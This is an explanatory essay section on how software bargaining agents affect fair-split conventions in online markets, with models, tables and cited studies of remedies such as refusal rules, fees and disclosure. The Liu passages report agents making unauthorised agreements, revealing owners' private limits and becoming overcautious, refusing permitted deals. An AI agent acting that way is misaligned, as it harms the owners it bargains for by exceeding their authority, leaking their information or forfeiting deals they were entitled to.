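A platform could calculate an upper limit on how much agents add to the exploitable share of buyers without testing any of them. If software decides for the buyer in 3% of encounters, it can add at most three percentage points, even if every copy accepts every demand. In the $10 experiment, demands for 60% became profitable only when exploitable agents made up about 6% of partners. This limit would be far less reassuring where sellers can easily try many buyers, or can recognise the software before they name a price.

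## What developers, deployers and market operators can change

People who build, deploy or host bargaining software can change four things that determine whether a fair convention survives: the share of agents that are exploitable, how steeply the others retaliate, how hard it is to try another partner, and what a demander can learn about a partner before naming a price. Nearly every remedy leaves someone worse off, usually an honest trader or the owner of an agent that holds firm.

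### Reducing the exploitable share

The most direct remedy is to repair or remove the softest products. In the earlier example of a bicycle market with 1,000 buyers, the soft Agent B had only 40 users but took part in 16% of encounters, while the firm Agent A took part in 24%. The table shows the effect of a market operator excluding one or both agents, assuming that their users leave the market.

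| Who bargains for buyers | Average from demanding 60% | Average from demanding half | Greedy sellers earn less by |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Agent A and Agent B | 0.467 | 0.488 | 4% |
| People only | 0.474 | 0.480 | 1% |
| People and Agent A | 0.441 | 0.486 | 9% |

Excluding only the soft agent doubles the margin that protects the convention, but excluding all software agents makes the market less safe than excluding none, because the firm agent refuses greedy demands more often than people do.

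eBay's new terms are blunter and bar AI agents, including any system that tries to place orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission (Value Added Resource, *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*). PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* gives the starting date as 20 February 2026. The terms don't cover bargaining, but they limit how often software decides alone whether to accept a price. Human review helps only if the owner judges the price, because an owner who approves whatever the agent has negotiated is as exploitable as the agent. eBay could also use its permissions to admit only agents that bargain firmly, though it would have to test them first.

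A developer can make a soft agent much safer, without making it tougher, by having it collect a second quote. Suppose 5% of sellers are greedy. A soft agent that takes the cheaper of two quotes pays a greedy price only if both sellers are greedy, so a greedy seller who reaches such an agent succeeds at most 5% of the time. If these agents make up 10% of encounters, a greedy seller can exploit at most 0.5% of encounters. That is far below the 5.9% at which demanding 90% of the pie becomes worthwhile for a seller who loses 5% of the pie with each new attempt.

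This default loses no deals, and nobody has to define a fair price. But it works less well as more sellers become greedy. If half were greedy, the same agents could count as 5%. The default also has to be built in, because the models in Microsoft's simulated market usually took the first proposal they received.

### Agents that refuse

Developers can also release agents that reject unfair offers. Song and colleagues modeled this remedy in a population with 100 human proposers, who offer 0.5 or 0.1, and 100 human receivers, who insist on 0.5 or settle for 0.1. In the model, people copy successful members of their own group, including AI agents, and very rarely switch strategy at random. Song and colleagues calculated how much time the population would spend in each possible state over a very long run.

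When people paid little attention to differences in earnings, a single AI receiver that insisted on 0.5 was enough to make both human proposers and human receivers fair. When people almost always copied whoever earned more, it took about 58 such receivers. AI proposers that always offered 0.5 were much less effective. They made human proposers fair and human receivers only partly fair when people paid little attention to earnings, and they had no effect when people almost always copied the higher earner.

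The payoffs explain why strict AI receivers discourage low offers and fair AI proposers don't. A low offer earns the proposer 0.9 from a lenient receiver and nothing from a strict one, while a fair offer always earns 0.5. Low offers therefore earn more on average once more than five ninths of receivers are lenient. The same threshold applies to any demand for 90% that strict receivers always refuse. Each strict AI receiver lowers the lenient share, but a fair AI proposer leaves it unchanged, so human proposers can go on exploiting lenient receivers. A fair AI proposer also gives lenient and strict receivers the same 0.5, so nobody learns to be strict from dealing with it.

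All the AI receivers in the model are strict. Song and colleagues did not study lenient ones, but the same threshold applies whether lenient receivers are people or software. If 60 of 100 receivers are lenient, a low offer earns 0.54. Adding eight strict agents lowers this to exactly 0.5.

The figure of 58 strict agents is a long-run result, not the point at which low offers lose their advantage. When all 100 human receivers are lenient, a low offer still earns 0.57 with 58 strict agents present, and it takes 80 to reduce that to what a fair offer earns. With fewer than 80, such a population can become fair only through an extremely unlikely run of random changes and copying of less profitable strategies.

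Even as a long-run result, 58 strict receivers appears too low. When the model's published equations are solved directly, fairness takes over at 76. With 57 or fewer strict receivers, the calculation involves numbers too large for standard computer arithmetic, which may be why fairness seemed to take over at 58. The related finding that 20 strict receivers and 38 fair proposers work as well as 58 strict receivers is in doubt for the same reason.

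Song and colleagues also tested an AI proposer that knows each receiver's threshold and offers 0.5 only to those who insist on it, and 0.1 to lenient receivers. About eight of these proposers were enough under the strongest selection.

| AI agents added | Number reported | Solving the equations directly | Unfair behaviour stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict receivers | 58 | 76 | 80 |
| Discriminating proposers | 8 | 13 | 25 |
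| Fair proposers | No number works | No number works | No number works |

The last column assumes that everyone else starts out unfair. For discriminating proposers, it gives the number at which a human receiver earns as much by insisting on 0.5 as by accepting 0.1. A company that wants to restore a lost convention should plan for these larger numbers, because the long-run results take far longer to appear than any market will last.

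Protecting a convention that still exists takes much less than restoring one that has collapsed. If 100 people offer half and one discriminating proposer joins them, a lenient receiver earns about 0.8% less than a strict one. That difference is enough for selection to work against lenient receivers, whose numbers would otherwise drift.

A discriminating proposer takes 90% of the gain from every soft buyer it recognises. People who lose money this way learn to be strict, but agents that a company keeps soft do not. The proposer has to predict what each buyer will accept, and Song and colleagues assumed that its predictions are always correct.

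The researchers tested a wide range of payoffs, selection strengths and numbers of agents. The population spent nearly all its time in the fair state in about 88% of cases with fair proposers and strict receivers, and in about half of cases with discriminating proposers. These percentages depend on which cases the researchers included, so they don't measure how likely either remedy is to work in a real market.

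### Earlier models of helpful agents

The idea of adding a few reliably fair agents predates today's language models. In *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019) modelled an ultimatum game in which one proposer makes an offer to nine responders, and the offer stands only if at least five accept. The groups of ten were drawn from a population of 100. Selfish behaviour dominated without artificial agents. When 10% of the population were artificial agents that always offered a high share and refused a low one, more than 80% of the population behaved this way in the long run.

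The researchers also tested the voting rule on 400 people online, without artificial agents. In groups of ten, the average offer to the group was 26.5% of the money when one acceptance was enough and 35.4% when all nine responders had to accept. In groups of five, it rose from 27.9% to 32.8%. Proposers evidently understood that a stricter rule made low offers riskier.

A market operator could require unanimous acceptance when buyers purchase together. Suppose a seller demands 90% of the gain from nine buyers, each of whom has a 10% chance of being represented by a soft agent that accepts, while all other agents refuse. If any one member can accept for the group, the demand succeeds 61% of the time, which is above the 56% needed to make it worthwhile. If all nine must accept, it almost never succeeds, and it would succeed only 39% of the time even if 90% of the agents were soft.

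However, requiring unanimity can also block honest sellers. If each member independently accepts a 60% demand four times in five, all nine accept it only 13% of the time. A majority rule would let most 60% demands through and, when few members are soft, would block the 90% demand almost as well as unanimity does.

Cimpeanu and Stewart designed their artificial agents to move a selfish population towards fairness. As responders, the agents followed a gradual refusal rule, accepting higher offers more often. As proposers, they tried to infer the least each person would accept and offered exactly that, so people gained by insisting on more.

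A person who raises a low offer gives more to every human partner who would have accepted less, and benefits only because the artificial agents accept more often. If $f(r)$ is the probability that an agent accepts an offer of $r$, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of encounters with agents, the fairer offer can last only where

$$(1-r)\,f'(r) - f(r) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is the odds of meeting a person instead of an agent, much like the odds in the slope condition. The rarer agents are, the more steeply their acceptance rate has to rise. In the main simulations, agents made up a tenth of encounters and accepted a 25% offer half the time. By this equation, their acceptance rate has to climb from 10% to 90% over a range of offers about nine percentage points wide. If agents made up a fifth of encounters, the range could be about twice as wide.

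Even with steep enough refusals, the population could reach three outcomes: people became fairer to everyone, stayed selfish, or made fairer offers that artificial agents would accept while refusing each other's offers. Cimpeanu and Stewart found that moving the point of 50% acceptance from an offer of 25% to an equal split could prevent the third outcome. But an agent with that rule rejects half of all equal offers, which few owners would tolerate.

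In their 2026 review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues point out that models of this kind usually treat artificial agents as independent, although one company may own and coordinate many of them. By setting a strict default, a single company could supply all 80 strict receivers in Song and colleagues' model at once, and it could remove them just as quickly with one bad update.

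### What a strict default costs its owner

In the model by Song and colleagues, strict agents keep refusing even when every human proposer offers 0.1, so they earn nothing, and real owners would switch them off. Agents lose little by refusing when greedy offers are rare, so strict defaults are much easier to introduce while a fair convention still holds.

How much an agent loses by refusing also depends on how it refuses. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested agents against scripted opponents in consumer negotiations such as refunds, bills and private sales. An agent that never conceded closed only 3% of deals, because opponents nearly always walked away. Another accepted the first offer and closed every deal, but in 99% of cases the terms were worse than its owner's limit. A careful agent shared useful evidence, appealed when an opponent called an offer final, and asked its owner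 before accepting doubtful terms. It closed 82% of deals and obtained, on average, 70% of the best available improvement over the owner's limit.

The stubborn agent's failure is weak evidence against refusing unfair offers, because the agent also refused to move from its opening demand. The careful agent shows that an agent can hold out for good terms and still close most deals, at least against opponents that follow fixed rules. Its design drew on knowledge of how the tests were built, so its results show what was possible rather than what a new product would achieve.

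Telling a language model to be more careful may make it too cautious. When Liu added protective instructions to one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, it broke fewer duties to its owner, but its deal rate fell from 59% to 26% and the share of cases it handled correctly fell by seven percentage points. Liu then added ordinary program code that checked each binding step before the model could take it. This stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it didn't stop the model from revealing private information in its messages.

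A refusal rule fits naturally in the code that checks each acceptance. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* describes a simple agent whose standards fall as its turns run out, slowly at first and then quickly. On its last turn, it accepts anything within its owner's hard limit. If the agent were buying a bicycle with a limit of $80, a patient seller who knew this could wait for the last turn and charge the full $80, taking the entire gain even though the agent had looked firm until then.

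A developer could avoid this by giving the agent a refusal rule that is separate from the owner's limit and doesn't soften with time. For example, the agent might accept a final demand for 60% of the gain three times in four, and one for 90% one time in three. If all retaliators followed this rule and fewer than a third of partners were exploitable, either demand would earn less on average than an equal split in a single encounter. The owner would still get most of the mildly unfair deals, which are the ones where they would lose the most by refusing.

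### Whose idea of fairness?

A company that gives millions of agents the same refusal rule also gives them the same standard for a fair share. Some sellers will sincerely disagree with that standard, and agents that can't be persuaded will turn them down along with the greedy ones. A default that mainly refuses extreme demands reduces this problem, since fewer honest disagreements are likely to be that large. Refusing such demands also costs the owner less.

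Agents that agree on a fairness rule can still fail to reach a deal. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that both want an equal split but have different information about what the item is worth. Suppose both agents know that the seller would accept $40 for a bicycle. If the seller's agent estimates that the bicycle is worth $90 to the buyer, it considers $65 fair. If the buyer's agent estimates $80, it considers $60 fair and sees a price of $65 as a demand for 62.5% of the gain, so the deal may fail even though neither agent is seeking more than half.

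Xie argues that verification helps only when it covers the point in dispute. Proof that the seller's agent follows an equal-split rule would show that the price was not an attempt at exploitation, but it would not bring the two estimates of the bicycle's value closer together. Evidence about that value could. A strict agent should therefore say what information would change its answer, and a platform could provide a standard way to supply it. Sellers may provide too little verification because buyers receive part of the benefit, though Xie notes that sellers may also provide too much when verification helps them extract more.

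### Charging for repeated attempts

Refusals do little to deter greedy demands when an agent can go straight to another partner, so a market operator may need to make each new attempt more expensive. By the earlier calculation for a flat cost per attempt, the fee would have to be at least 84 cents to deter a bicycle seller who wants an extra $16 in a market where 5% of buyers are exploitable. Honest sellers would pay the fee too, and one who had to approach ten buyers to find one who wants a bicycle would pay $8.42, or 42% of the $20 that a fair sale brings in.

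The operator could instead charge only for final offers that the other side refuses. If 5% of buyers are exploitable and everyone else refuses, a seller who insists on $76 is refused 19 times per sale on average, and the fees add up to the full $16. A seller who asks for half would pay about four cents per sale if buyers refused equal offers as rarely as people did in the $10 experiment described earlier. One who honestly asks for 60% would pay about 22 cents.

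The fee would also have to vary with the value of the deal. A fee of 84 cents is large for a $12 purchase but far too small to deter greedy demands over a house. Traders could avoid the fee by presenting their real offers as informal enquiries, and buyers might refuse good offers just to cost a competitor money. The operator could reduce the second problem by charging only after several refusals, but this would give every greedy seller a few free attempts.

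Platforms already limit automated activity for other reasons. According to CX Network, eBay has said that its rules on agents allow it to apply "appropriate safeguards and usage limits". A limit on requests makes it harder for greedy agents to search for soft ones, but it also stops buyers' agents from comparing prices, which is one of the best protections for soft agents. Platforms would do better to limit how many different buyers a seller can approach with final demands than how many quotes a buyer can collect.

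### Hiding limits and disclosing agents

An agent should keep its owner's limit private. In Liu's tests, the careful agent lost its entire gain when it added one sentence stating the limit, because the scripted opponent then offered that amount and refused to move. Real opponents often bargain less hard, so this is close to a worst case. But the mistake is common, with rates ranging from 2% to 80% of negotiations across the 17 language models Liu tested. Filtering an agent's messages before they go out could prevent many of these disclosures without making the agent refuse more deals.

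It is harder to decide whether an agent should reveal that it is artificial. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* requires AI agents that access its services under its agreement with sellers to identify themselves as automated and to stop if Amazon asks. The announced requirements don't cover how an agent should respond to an unfair offer.

Disclosure can protect people who bargain for themselves. Suppose 10% of buyers use software, 30% of that software is soft, and nobody else is exploitable. If sellers can't tell who uses software, the exploitable share is 3% and everyone has to impose a slope of 0.03. Once software identifies itself, people who bargain in person no longer need to retaliate to deter this kind of greed, but the firm software agents have to impose the 0.43 slope calculated earlier for a group that is 30% soft.

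Cimpeanu and Stewart modelled disclosure as a choice the artificial agent makes. The agent does best by either always or never revealing what it is, depending on how people react and whether openness helps it judge what they will accept. Openness is often better if it improves this judgment and people don't change their behaviour too much. The model did not settle how people bargain with someone they believe to be an AI, which is a question for experiments.

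In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) found that people offer less to players they believe are AI. They put 2,234 people in groups of three to divide 12 points over ten rounds, and any two members could agree on a split without the third. Each player's screen labelled the others as human or AI, but everyone was human, and players didn't know how they themselves were labelled.

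In groups that mixed human and AI labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, their opening proposals gave 3.33 points to the human and 2.39 to the supposed AI. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds. Lower payments within agreements accounted for about 71% of it and exclusion from agreements for the rest. Describing the AI as acting on a person's behalf made no clear difference, so owners can't rely on sellers' sympathy.

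The labelled players gave in no more easily than the others, so the label alone attracted worse offers. Real software that gave in more easily could fare even worse. But the labelled players couldn't adjust to how others saw them, whereas a developer can make an agent firmer once it has to identify itself. Groups in which everyone was labelled as AI earned an average of £0.77 per round, nearly as much as the £0.81 earned by all-human groups. The disadvantage therefore came mostly from being labelled differently from someone else in the group.

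An operator could help firm agents, for example by certifying products that pass a test of their acceptance curve. Sellers would then have less reason to try greedy demands on certified agents. Uncertified agents would become easier to exploit, since the missing certificate would be a strong sign that they are soft, but their owners would also have a visible reason to switch to a certified product. The certificate should state only that an agent refuses unfair demands often enough, not which terms it has accepted.

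Operators also decide whether traders can see refused offers. Completed sales alone make greedy offers seem more successful than they are, and publishing refusals would correct this. Publication would make refusals a better deterrent if the chance of acceptance falls steeply enough as offers get greedier, but otherwise it would show every seller that greedy offers are profitable. An operator should therefore measure this acceptance curve privately, and strengthen refusals if it is too shallow, before publishing anything.
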